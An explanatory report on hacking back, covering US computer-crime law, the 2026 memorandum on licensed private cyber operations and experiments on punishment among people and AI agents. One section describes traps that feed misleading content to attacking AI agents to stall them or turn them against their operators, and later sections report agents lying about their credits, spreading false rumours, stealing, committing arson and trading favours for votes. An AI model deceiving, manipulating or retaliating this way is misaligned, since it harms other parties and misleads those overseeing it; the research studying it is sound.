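Hacking back means responding to an attack by entering or damaging the attacker's computer systems. Private companies in the United States may not do this, even if they have been robbed. Since 2013, companies and commentators have proposed changing this, and in August 2026 the US government announced a programme under which some companies would break into criminals' systems on its behalf.

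The case for involving companies rests largely on a shortage of police. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cybercrime in 2025, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) cites the security writer Tom Uren's argument that the FBI can pursue only the highest-priority groups, while the military and the intelligence agencies have other priorities.

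### Where US law draws the line

*Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that a company can do most things inside its own network but takes a legal risk as soon as it reaches outside. This table summarises the paper's account.

| Measure | Example | Position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Block a hostile agent | Lawful |
| Decoy | Run a fake server and record what intruders do there | Generally lawful on the company's own network |
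| Tracking marker | Plant a file that reports who opens it | Lawful on the company's own network, risky once a thief has copied the file elsewhere |
| Scouting | Probe the attacker's network | Risky, and possibly a crime |
| Entering or damaging | Retrieve stolen files, or flood the attacker's server | Illegal without government authority |

The main obstacle to hacking back is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and knowingly sending code or commands to damage one. A good motive is not a defence, so a company that enters a thief's server only to retrieve its own files still breaks the law. A later law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lets companies monitor and defend their own systems but excludes operations against an attacker's systems.

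The line can be hard to see in practice. Raghavan and colleagues describe a company that catches fraudsters trying to trick its finance chief into sending them money. The company builds a fake payment website, invites the fraudsters to enter their bank details and records where they connect from. These steps are routine, but if the website also installed a program on the fraudsters' computer to record what they typed, the company could be breaking both hacking and wiretapping laws. A tracking marker can even cross the line without further action by the company, because the thief carries it across, which is also when it becomes most useful to the victim.

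The same rule applies when a company uses an AI agent. A defensive agent could act against an intruder on the company's own machines at little legal risk. If the agent then followed the intruder onto someone else's server, the company could face the same charges and lawsuits as if an employee had done it.

### Asking a court first

Companies that want to do more than defend themselves can already act lawfully through the courts. In 2013 Microsoft, working with the FBI, used a civil seizure warrant to disrupt a network of hijacked computers that criminals had used to steal more than $500 million from financial institutions. In 2020 it obtained an emergency court order and disabled the addresses of the servers that controlled Trickbot, another criminal network. In 2026 Google used court orders to take down dozens of web domains belonging to IPIDEA, a large network that routes traffic through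 home internet connections.

The company gathers the evidence, but a judge decides whether it justifies a takedown. Raghavan and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies on cybersecurity, call this approach tried and tested. However, a judge hearing an emergency request usually hears only one side, and an American order is of little use against a server whose owner and host are both beyond the court's reach.

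### Failed bills and standing objections

Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither version passed. The bill would have let victims, after notifying the FBI, enter an attacker's system to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack.

Later bills would license selected companies to strike back instead of allowing every victim to do so. *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (Office of Congressman David Schweikert, 2025) announced a bill that would let the executive branch license operators to pursue foreign cybercriminals. Senator Mike Lee introduced another, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* (U.S. Senate), in July 2026. Hardy writes that Lee's bill was making no progress when the White House acted on its own four weeks later.

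One long-standing objection to hacking back is that the victim may blame the wrong party. Sophisticated attackers work through machines they have taken over, including company servers, university networks and personal devices. A victim may therefore identify the attacking machine correctly and still be wrong about who controls it.

Striking back at a hijacked machine harms another victim. If a criminal has hijacked a university's server, disabling it deprives the university of its server, while the criminal loses only the time needed to find another. The strike can also harm unrelated customers, since one physical computer in a data centre may be running programs for several of them. Innocent owners can sue under the hacking law, but first they have to find out who struck them.

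The attacker may also retaliate. When the FBI and its partners disrupted Flax Typhoon, a China-based operation, hackers flooded them with traffic and stopped only when they realised they were attacking the FBI. A private company would not have that protection. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that companies also fear for the safety of their staff, particularly if they are asked to act against drug cartels. Other governments may also object, since they could see American companies' operations on their territory as a breach of sovereignty (The National, 2026).

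### The August 2026 memorandum

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). This memorandum orders federal officials to create a programme in which private US companies carry out two kinds of operation against foreign criminal groups. In a surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a system to collect information. In an effects operation, it disrupts, damages or destroys a system or the data on it. The memorandum sets these conditions:

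- A company must sign a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security and pass checks on its staff, premises, skills and record of cyber operations. Officials must evaluate it again at least once a year.
- The programme has two directors, one from each department. They must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts.
- The directors cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law.
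- Either department may require a company to set aside at least $1 million as a bond or in escrow (with a third party), which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.
- A company that discovers it has exceeded its approval must stop and report this immediately. The memorandum's examples are hitting a US person, a computer in the United States or a computer that a US person controls.

The examples in the last condition protect only Americans. If criminals hijacked a French hospital's server, the hospital would have to rely on the terms of the particular approval or on the general requirement to respect international obligations.

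The memorandum excludes a group only if it is an institutional part of a foreign government or operates wholly under that government's direction, and officials are to assume that neither is true unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. CSIS describes the memorandum as forbidding action against groups associated with a state, but the text would allow action against a gang that a government merely pays or tolerates. Such gangs are common, especially in Russia, and an operation against one could provoke the government behind it. CSIS also warns that working out a group's ties to a state can take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed.

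None of this allows victims to retaliate on their own. A victim can pass information about an attack to a participating company, which can then propose an operation. A victim that has joined the programme can propose one against its own attacker. Either way, the government decides whether to act, and the company works for the government under its supervision. The programme also does not help with ordinary commercial disputes. If the seller of the false prices is an American company, the retailer cannot ask for an operation against it.

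The legal basis is uncertain. The hacking law has an exception for authorised law enforcement work, and the memorandum treats participating companies as part of that work. Hardy cites the legal scholar Jill Goldenziel, who observes that no court has tested whether the exception covers a private company. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026) finds nothing in the memorandum that would protect even a company covered by the exception from civil lawsuits if it damages an innocent party's system. The law firm adds that if an operation led to a prosecution, a company might have to disclose its tools in court and let defence lawyers question its staff.

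CSIS recommends that Congress give participating companies blanket legal protection for the first year. That would probably attract more companies, but it would remove one of their main reasons to be careful. Requiring written approval partly makes up for this, because a company must also persuade an official. If Congress does protect the companies, the government ought to compensate the innocent owners itself.

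### Have the operating procedures appeared?

The two directors had 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to set the programme's operating procedures, which must be in place before any company can begin an operation. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported on 15 October that the administration was still arranging to staff the leadership, and that payment and protections for companies remained unresolved. The procedures had not appeared publicly by early December, though officials may have finished them in private, since parts must follow a classified annex. The programme's first status report is due to White House officials by 8 February 2027, but it need not be made public.

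### How the programme differs from letters of marque

News reports quickly called the companies "cyber privateers". Privateers were private ships with a government license, called a letter of marque, to attack enemy shipping. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to issue such letters, though the federal government has not done so since the War of 1812.

An older kind of licence, the letter of reprisal, was closer to self-help. In medieval Europe, a merchant who was robbed abroad and could not get justice there could ask his own ruler for permission to seize goods of equal value from the robber's countrymen. As in a feud, innocent people could lose their property.

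By 1812 the system had more safeguards. An American privateer's owners had to post a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 if the crew was larger than 150. The captain chose which ships to attack, but a prize court had to rule that a capture was lawful before anybody could sell the ship and cargo. The owners and crew then shared the proceeds, which gave them a strong incentive to take part and a reason to win in court.

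The 2026 memorandum reverses this order. Officials approve each target beforehand, and no court routinely reviews the operation afterwards. Judges are involved beforehand only where existing law requires it, such as when an operation affects an American's constitutional rights. A foreign owner who thinks the government has made a mistake has no equivalent of a prize court, and the memorandum states that it creates no rights enforceable against the United States. Companies also receive no share of what they recover, and Hardy expects the lack of any apparent financial reward to keep good companies away.

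Senator Lee's bill is closer to the old model. It would make a bond compulsory and require the licence holder to keep a log of its activities for five years. The president could claim up to 15% of the assets a holder recovered and use the money for bounties. But the bill has no prize court, where a privateer could lose a case, and it would bar lawsuits over any act that the licence expressly authorised.

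### Defences that exploit an attacking agent's weaknesses

An attacking AI agent offers defenders a new kind of target. It decides what to do next based on what it reads on a victim's system, so misleading material there can confuse it or turn it against its operator. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese tested this in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) by having agents built on commercial language models attack practice systems protected by such defences. Some defences aimed to waste the attacker's time and money, and others to compromise the machine running the agent. The defences worked in more than 95% of trials.

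The result is now mainly of historical interest, because it came from 2024 models and developers have since trained newer ones to resist misleading instructions. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky later tested a wider range of traps in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), and by May 2026 Raghavan and colleagues had described defensive agents that could set up decoys as needed.

Stalling an agent inside a decoy has very different legal and practical consequences from compromising the machine behind it. Stalling resembles an ordinary honeypot, and a mistake does little harm to an innocent deployer. Compromising the machine is still hacking back, even though the agent came to the defender, and a court might well treat it like a spring gun. The attacker might also have hijacked the machine from someone else.

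### When both sides are agents

Agents' speed strengthens the case for automatic shielding but not for licensed attacks. An agent can break in, copy a customer list and leave within minutes, while the directors of the federal programme must review and approve each operation in writing. The memorandum encourages automation but keeps this requirement. The programme might therefore work against servers that a gang uses for months, but it cannot stop an attack in progress. Automating the operations is also risky, and Crowell & Moring warn that AI tools will outpace human oversight and could exceed an approval and cost the company its bond.

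Even a low error rate can do serious harm when many agents visit a site. Suppose 10,000 agents visit the retailer's website in a day and 100 of them are hostile. The retailer's detector catches 99% of the hostile agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 99 hostile agents and 99 innocent ones, so a flagged agent is only 50% likely to be hostile. With the costs used earlier, blocking an agent does more good than harm if it is more than about 28% likely to be hostile, but the threshold for disabling it is 76%. The retailer should therefore block every agent it flags and disable none. Disabling them all, at $1,500 for each mistake, would cost innocent deployers $148,500 in one day.

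False identities are a greater danger, because they allow an outsider to start a fight. Suppose a data seller attacks the retailer with an agent disguised as a competitor's, and the retailer's software automatically disables the competitor's real agent. The competitor's software detects this attack and strikes back. Two innocent companies are now fighting, and the seller has spent almost nothing. The more forceful and predictable a company's retaliation is, the more useful it is to someone who wants to direct it at a third party. If the retailer only blocked agents, the competitor would only lose some sales.

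Better identification would prevent this deception but would not help with a hijacked agent, which belongs to the deployer whose name it carries and has valid credentials. The deployer may have been careless, but it is also a victim, and its agent may be doing legitimate work for other customers. The retailer can safely end the connection, save its records and tell the deployer, which can shut the agent down without breaking into anything. For this to work fast enough, the retailer needs a contact at the deployer that will respond within seconds. A marketplace could require deployers to provide such a contact before their agents enter, and suspend any agent whose deployer failed to respond.

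## Experiments with people on peer and central punishment

In the history of feuds, duels and frontier settlement, courts, police and trade often arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. A laboratory experiment can change one rule at a time. Economists have used such experiments to compare peer punishment, in which participants pay to penalise one another, with central sanctioning, in which one designated authority penalises people on the group's behalf.

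### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use the public goods game, in which players can keep their money or put it into a project that benefits everyone. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a typical version. Four players receive 20 tokens each, and every token put into the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, whoever contributed it.

If all four players contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player ends the round with 32. If one player contributes nothing, the project holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24, so the three contributors end with 24 and the free-rider with 44. Whatever the others do, a player who keeps all 20 tokens ends up 12 better off than by contributing them, but if all four keep their tokens, each ends with only 20. Four data buyers would be in a similar position if they agreed to check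 sellers' prices and share the results, since each would save money by leaving the checking to the others.

Peer punishment adds a second stage. The players see what everyone contributed and can fine one another, and each token a player spends on a fine takes three from the target. If the three contributors spend two tokens each, the free-rider loses 18 and ends with 26, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. The contributors end with 22. But if one of them leaves the fining to the other two, that player keeps 24 and the free-rider ends with 32, the same as if it had contributed. People can therefore free-ride on punishment too, so purely selfish players would neither contribute nor fine anyone.

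### What happens when players can fine each other

In 2000 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that students will pay to punish other players, in an experiment whose design many later studies copied. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) reports that groups that stayed together contributed an average of 7.5 tokens out of 20 without fines and 17 with them, while groups that changed every round contributed 3.7 and 11.5.

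In 2002 Fehr and Gächter ran another experiment with students in Zurich. Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, explain that players moved to a new group each round, so a punisher would not benefit if the offender behaved better later. Cooperation still flourished when players could punish and broke down when they could not. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to negative emotions towards free-riders.

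Higher contributions do not always mean higher earnings, because fines destroy money. Under the rules above, spending one token on a fine costs the group four tokens in total, while each extra token contributed to the project earns the group only 0.6. A fine therefore has to raise contributions by about seven tokens to make up for the loss.

### When the punished can strike back

The players in those games could not respond directly to a fine. Nikiforakis added a third stage that let them. After learning who had fined them, players could pay to fine those people in return, which is called counter-punishment. The experiment involved 84 students in groups of four. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in groups that stayed together for ten rounds:

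| Rules | All ten rounds | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| No fines | 3.5 | About 0 |
| Fines, with counter-punishment | 8.4 | About 3 |
| Fines, without counter-punishment | 14.8 | 12.5 |

Players retaliated against 30% of fines in these groups, and in about two-fifths of those cases the retaliation was harsher than the original fine. Fear of retaliation also led players to fine each other less often than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, even though there was more free-riding to punish. The fines were also less effective, with only 30% of players contributing more after being fined, compared with 89% in the earlier experiment. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), the published version of the study, reports that groups earned less than they did with no fines.

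This result may depend on anonymity. Nikiforakis gave players new identification numbers every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Andrighetto and co-authors let players keep their numbers and found no sign that counter-punishment lowered cooperation. Groups that could communicate contributed and earned more, whether or not they could retaliate. This suggests a marketplace should give agents lasting identities and let their deployers talk before anyone takes countermeasures.

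Companies usually make decisions in teams, but this may not make peer punishment much more effective. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) had some players decide in teams of three that discussed each move. When players could counter-punish, the benefits of punishment were modest for both teams and individuals.

### Players who punish the generous

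Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, with ten rounds with fines and ten without. In every city, some players fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment.

Average contributions varied much more between cities with fines than without. Without fines, they ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen. With fines, they ranged from 5.7 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Melbourne's average rose to 14.1, while Muscat's stayed at about 10. Fines raised contributions in 11 cities and made no clear difference in the other five. Contributions tended to be lower in cities where players punished generous contributors more.

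Revenge probably explains much of this. The game did not tell players who had fined them, but it was most likely the generous players, who had the most reason to punish free-riders. Players who had just been fined spent more on punishing people who contributed at least as much as they did. They were therefore guessing whom to retaliate against, as a deployer might if it could not tell whose agent had attacked it.

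Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. The data cover only sixteen cities, which differ in many other ways, so they can't show that weak courts cause people to punish the generous. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that informal punishment works better where formal institutions also work well, but Masten and Prufer's model implies that courts weaken a community's own enforcement. Both could be right if good courts lead people to punish less often but choose better targets.

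### Paying for a police force in advance

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, let players choose between peer and central punishment. In each round, each member of a group of five could stay out of the game for a safe €0.40 or take part. Those who took part could put €0.50 into a project, which multiplied the money by 3.1 and shared it among them.

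Players could punish free-riders in two ways. They could pay €0.50 after seeing the contributions to fine one free-rider €1, or they could pay €0.50 into a "police" fund before they knew whether anyone had free-ridden. Every free-rider then lost €1 for each player who had paid into the fund.

In the first ten rounds, players rarely used either kind of punishment. The experimenters then extended the fines to players who contributed to the project but did not help punish free-riders. Most players soon paid for the police, and punishment by individuals almost disappeared. Over the last ten rounds, a majority paid for the police 87.5% of the time.

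The police kept free-riding down but were expensive. If all five players contributed and paid for the police, each earned €0.55, compared with €1.05 if all contributed and nobody paid to punish. When Traulsen and colleagues tested the police fund without the option of individual fines, the extended fines cut average earnings by about a third. They could have made the police cheaper, but then they couldn't have told whether players preferred stability or higher earnings. Because the loss depends on the price they chose, its size is little guide to what a marketplace court would cost.

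The experiment is more informative about funding. If a marketplace relies on voluntary payments for its court, many members may leave others to pay. The marketplace could require everyone to pay, or its court could refuse to hear complaints from members who have not paid, as the judge does in Milgrom and colleagues' model.

These police also never fined the wrong person. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, varied how well players could observe one another's contributions. They found that the relative success of central punishment depended on this and on how well it avoided antisocial punishment.

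### Elected and randomly chosen monitors

A central punisher's success may also depend on how the punisher was chosen. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, studied farmers in Uganda. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011) reports that 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives played a version of the public goods game. Some groups had a monitor who could punish members. Members elected some of these monitors, and others were chosen at random. Farmers cooperated more under elected monitors, even though both kinds had the same powers.

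A purely selfish player would respond only to the likely cost of a fine, so the difference suggests that elected monitors had more legitimacy because the farmers had given them the right to punish. However, voters may choose people they already respect, so part of the effect could come from the monitor's character rather than the election.

Other experiments suggest that consent matters. *Strike one hundred to educate one*, a 2021 study of group punishment, cites a meta-analysis in which peer punishment worked better than central punishment, but adds that central punishment does better when group members elect the authority. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could transfer their power to punish to someone else. Peer punishment failed to stop free-riding, but groups sustained cooperation when members who did not want to punish gave their power to someone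 who would use it for the group.

Paying the punisher can undermine this trust. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) found that people contributed less to others after being punished by someone who was paid to do it. They argue that the payment makes people doubt the punisher's motives. A marketplace that keeps the fines it imposes might therefore get less compliance than one that gives the same fines to the victims.

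### How equal retaliation grows

People can also escalate a conflict while trying to retaliate equally. Shergill, Bays and colleagues tested this in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003) with six pairs of volunteers. A motor pressed a lever onto one person's finger, and the two then took turns pressing on each other's fingers, each trying to return the force they had just felt. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted by Althouse (2006), writes that they typically responded with about 40% more force than they had felt.

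The usual explanation is that the brain predicts the sensations a person's own movements will cause and weakens them. A push therefore feels lighter to the person giving it than to the person receiving it, so each person can honestly report that the other pushed harder.

A fixed overestimate compounds, as biased scorekeeping does in a feud. If each response is stronger than the last by a proportion r, then after n turns the force is

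F = F₀(1 + r)ⁿ

where F₀ is the original force. At 20% a turn, ten turns multiply the force by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. If the retailer and the data seller retaliated in this way over an $80 loss, the tenth reprisal would cost about $495. At 40% a turn, it would cost more than $2,300.

*Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, a 2016 follow-up that tested stronger forces, found that pairs settled at a stable level instead of escalating indefinitely. This can happen if the overestimate shrinks as the force grows. For example, if people return one unit of force as 1.4, two as 2.2 and three as exactly three, the exchange will level off at three. The sixfold figure therefore shows how much a fixed error can escalate an exchange, but it doesn't forecast how human conflicts develop.

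Two AI agents could compare exact records of what each had done, but their deployers might still value their own losses more highly than the other side's, or program the agents to retaliate with slightly more harm than they suffered. A marketplace can keep retaliation from escalating by setting the amount of compensation itself.

### Human and machine opponents

People may also escalate differently when they think they are facing a machine. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, tested this with 1,395 people in Britain. Each played 30 rounds of an auction against one opponent, either another person or an AI agent.

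The two players bid for a prize of 100 points. The higher bidder won, but both had to pay their final bids. A player who has bid 95 against an opponent's 100 loses 95 by giving up, but only 5 by winning with a bid of 105. The opponent then faces a similar choice, so bidding can climb well past 100. About 14% of pairs paid more than 100 on average.

Ferraz and Houf varied both the opponent and what they told people about it, without lying to anyone. Telling people that the opponent was or might be human raised the median price by 6.7 points. Telling them that it might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered the price by 8.8 points. Simply calling the opponent "an AI" made no detectable difference.

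The labels mainly changed how often people raised their bids when they were already winning, with no noticeable effect on how often they responded when they were behind. One possible reason is that people enjoy beating another person but see no point in pushing an optimising machine. Yet 61% of those told for certain that they faced a human guessed afterwards that they had faced an AI.

Playing against an AI agent also lowered prices, but it made peaceful settlements rarer. Both sides finished with a profit in 15% of human pairs, compared with 5% of pairs that included an agent. The agents had learned from 206 human pairs, and both sides had profited in only 28 of those, so agents built to cooperate might do better. The experiment also didn't match two agents against each other. The results are most relevant to a company's staff deciding whether to escalate a dispute. They may be calmer if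 they think of the other side as a program rather than a rival.

### Small stakes, short games and student players

The sums in these experiments were small. In Ferraz and Houf's auction, the whole 100-point prize was worth 20 pence, and players could not end up owing money. The experiments cannot show whether people would be less willing to take revenge if it put a business at risk, or would fight harder if their livelihood were at stake.

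Ten rounds may also be too few to judge peer punishment fairly. Fines cost money immediately, while their benefits build up later, and Traulsen and colleagues note that peer punishment may pay off only in the long run. But Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite evolutionary models suggesting that even long games may not raise earnings much when players have many ways to punish and retaliate.

Most of the players were students, apart from the Ugandan farmers and the British online panel. Herrmann and colleagues chose students to make the cities easier to compare, but older people or experienced managers may behave differently. The results may not apply to AI agents either, although researchers have begun to test language models in the same games.

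The experiments also leave out most of what a court does. In nearly all of them, a computer told players exactly what everyone had contributed, so nobody had to weigh evidence or hear an appeal. The experiments are therefore better evidence about enforcing a clear rule than about adjudication. In the retailer's dispute, somebody would first have to establish that 2,000 of the prices were false, and the seller might reject even an elected judge who got that wrong.

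## Experiments with AI agents that can punish or appeal

Researchers now run similar experiments with AI agents in place of people. A written prompt gives each agent its rules and usually a record of earlier rounds, and the agent replies with its move. Researchers can therefore try fines, courts and central enforcement in the same market, which is rarely possible with real institutions.

### One market under eight sets of rules

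In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market of 18 agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods and lost 1 point for each unit it made. It earned 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods, so it had to barter. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or cheat by taking the goods and sending nothing back. Ng and Shen prompted every agent to maximise its own points and told it that it had no obligation to cooperate.

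Agents could trade only with their neighbours, but they could message everyone and had a record of each partner's behaviour. The market ran for 200 rounds under each set of rules. Saboteurs that always cheated joined in three waves and made up 16 of the 34 traders in the last 50 rounds. The table shows the average points an honest agent earned.

| Rules | How they worked | First 50 rounds (no saboteurs) | Last 50 rounds (16 saboteurs) | All 200 rounds |
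|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both sides agreed, a neutral program carried out the trade, so neither could cheat | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents saw reputation scores, could cut off neighbours and could ask for new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Central governance | A program monitored everyone and warned, fined or suspended offenders | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| No formal rules | Agents relied on messages and past experience | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
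| Contracts | Both sides could sign a contract with a 6-point penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone saw a trust score for every agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaint court | A victim could pay 1 point to file a complaint | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent could anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

No market collapsed, even when saboteurs made up almost half of the traders. Among agents allowed to use self-help, those that could cut off a cheat earned 12% more than agents with no formal rules, while those that could fine one another earned 43% less.

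Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for fines to agents leaving the punishing to others. This can't be the whole explanation. Agents that ignored the option to fine should have done about as well as agents with no formal rules, but the agents that could fine were already far behind them before the first saboteur arrived. They may have fined one another, or traded less for fear of fines.

Agents rarely filed complaints with the court, which is similarly puzzling. The court checked complaints against a public record of trades, so real victims should nearly always have won. An agent who won received 3 points, or 2 after the filing fee, and one who lost was down 3 points in all, so filing was worthwhile for anyone with a better than 60% chance of winning. Honest agents earned about 50% more under central governance, which didn't wait for complaints, than under the court, and earnings were the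 most equal of the eight. But central governance penalised agents for producing or trading too little as well as for cheating, so it may have helped partly by making them produce and trade more.

Contracts failed because agents avoided them. Agents completed only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 under no formal rules, and broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Ng and Shen report that contracts and mediation were the most effective ways to sustain cooperation in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simpler games. Contracts probably did worse in this experiment because agents had to take the extra steps of proposing, reviewing and signing them.

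Agents used mediation for 58% of trades because it prevented cheating and charged no fee. Despite its name, the mediator was closer to an automatic escrow service. It did not hear disputes, so it would not have caught the retailer's false prices.

### Saboteurs that spread rumours

Ng and Shen then tested the mediated market against cleverer saboteurs. The saboteurs still cheated automatically in every trade, but DeepSeek-V3 now wrote their messages. Ng and Shen tried six versions of the saboteurs' prompt, improving it as they went.

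Crude lies did little damage, because honest agents could check them against the record of trades. In the best attack, saboteurs cited a real trade and added an accusation that nobody could check, for example that a trader was saving its best deals for someone else. The saboteurs also made hundreds of attractive offers they did not intend to honour. In rounds 51 to 100, trade between honest agents fell by 29%. Over the whole run, honest agents earned 13% less than they had against the simple saboteurs.

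They still scored 1,350 points, more than agents with no formal rules had, but those agents had faced only the simple saboteurs. The experiment also ran each condition only once. The first version of the new prompt actually raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra trade it brought. If the increase was luck instead, luck could also explain the small gaps between some rules, though it is less likely to explain why agents earned more than twice as much under mediation as under fines.

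### Retaliation in simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents far more freedom. It placed ten agents in each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents could talk, write, trade credits and pass laws. They could also punch one another, steal credits and set fire to buildings, all of which their instructions described as criminal. An agent that ran out of energy died.

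Fighting broke out within hours in the town that used Grok 4.1 Fast. An agent named Blackbox punched another, Anchor, which punched back in the same minute. An hour later a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. Anchor threatened to put a bounty on Flora. By the end of the first day, half of the agents had broken the rules. The agents kept retaliating until, within days, all of them had died.

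The Claude Sonnet 4.6 town had the same rules and roles but no violence, theft or arson. All ten of its agents survived, and they put forward 58 proposals. However, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none.

Deaths are a poor measure of how much agents feuded. In the Gemini 3 Flash town, everyone survived even though crime rose throughout. The GPT-5-mini town had very little crime, but all its agents died because they failed to sustain themselves.

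The clearest case of provoked retaliation occurred in the mixed town. Kade, an agent running on Claude, had committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent, also called Flora, burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

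The agents could have voted to punish Flora, but a proposal needed the support of 70% of them, and only about 55% of the votes cast in the mixed town were in favour. Kade's theft therefore looks like self-help in a town whose central authority was close to deadlock, though one episode is not enough to show that a better authority would have prevented it.

Agents could also break fewer rules when they lived with other models. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a Grok-only town, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. These figures come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same broad pattern, but they used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

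### Punishment without retaliation

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found almost no retaliation among agents running on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of relatively small models. The agents played the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had run with students. Fines raise people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens out of 20, but they lowered the agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

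Agents using three of the middle-sized models fined generous contributors more heavily than free-riders. People who punish generous contributors are probably acting largely out of revenge, but agents using two of these models did so in the first round, before anyone had been fined. For all six model sizes, the fines an agent received in one round were almost uncorrelated with those it imposed in the next (correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.12).

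The prompts may explain this. The punishment prompt that Teo reproduces lists each player's contribution in the current round but not who had been fined earlier, and fines were anonymous. An agent that didn't know it had been fined could hardly retaliate, so the result is weak evidence of what these models would do if they knew who had attacked them.

### Reasoning models and free-riding

An earlier experiment raised the concern that better reasoning makes agents less cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, agents chose between a group whose members could punish or reward one another and a group whose members could not.

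Llama 3.3, an ordinary language model, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20 and nearly always chose the group with sanctions. The early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens and chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time. The reason given in its written explanations was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

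Every model also rewarded more often than it punished, the reverse of what players did in the human experiment that inspired this one. This matters for a marketplace because rewards cannot deter an agent that doesn't want the group's approval.

These models are now old, and two of the reasoning models had only one run each. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests six models in a related game, including newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It only partly repeats the earlier experiment because it compares model families rather than comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones. Without communication or a manager, Claude agents contributed something in every round, Grok 3 agents in 16% of rounds and Qwen Plus agents in none.

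### What a manager added

Seyedin and colleagues also made one agent in each group of five a manager, which saw what everyone had contributed and could fine or reward them. Grok's cooperation rate rose from 16% to 100%, which the researchers present as evidence that enforcement can rescue a group from free-riding.

The comparison does not isolate the manager's effect, because groups with a manager could also send messages and the groups they were compared with could not. In a separate test, communication alone raised Grok's cooperation to 95% and Qwen's to 62%. Qwen's rate with a manager was between 56% and 76%, so the manager may have added little. In the study, contributing a single token was enough to count as cooperation.

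Its results on elections are more useful. Permanent managers got more cooperation than elected ones, whereas farmers in the Ugandan experiment cooperated more with monitors they had elected. Groups made up of a single model held 27 elections and never replaced a manager. When the job was paid, agents running on five of the six models privately offered favours for votes, compared with two models when it was unpaid. A marketplace that lets agents elect their judge should not rely on the next election to remove a bad judge.

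### Why the results clash

The experiments differ in several ways that could affect whether agents retaliate.

| Study | Models | Instructions | Means of punishment | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Shen | DeepSeek-V3 | Maximise your own points | Anonymous fines | 200 rounds | Agents with fines earned the least |
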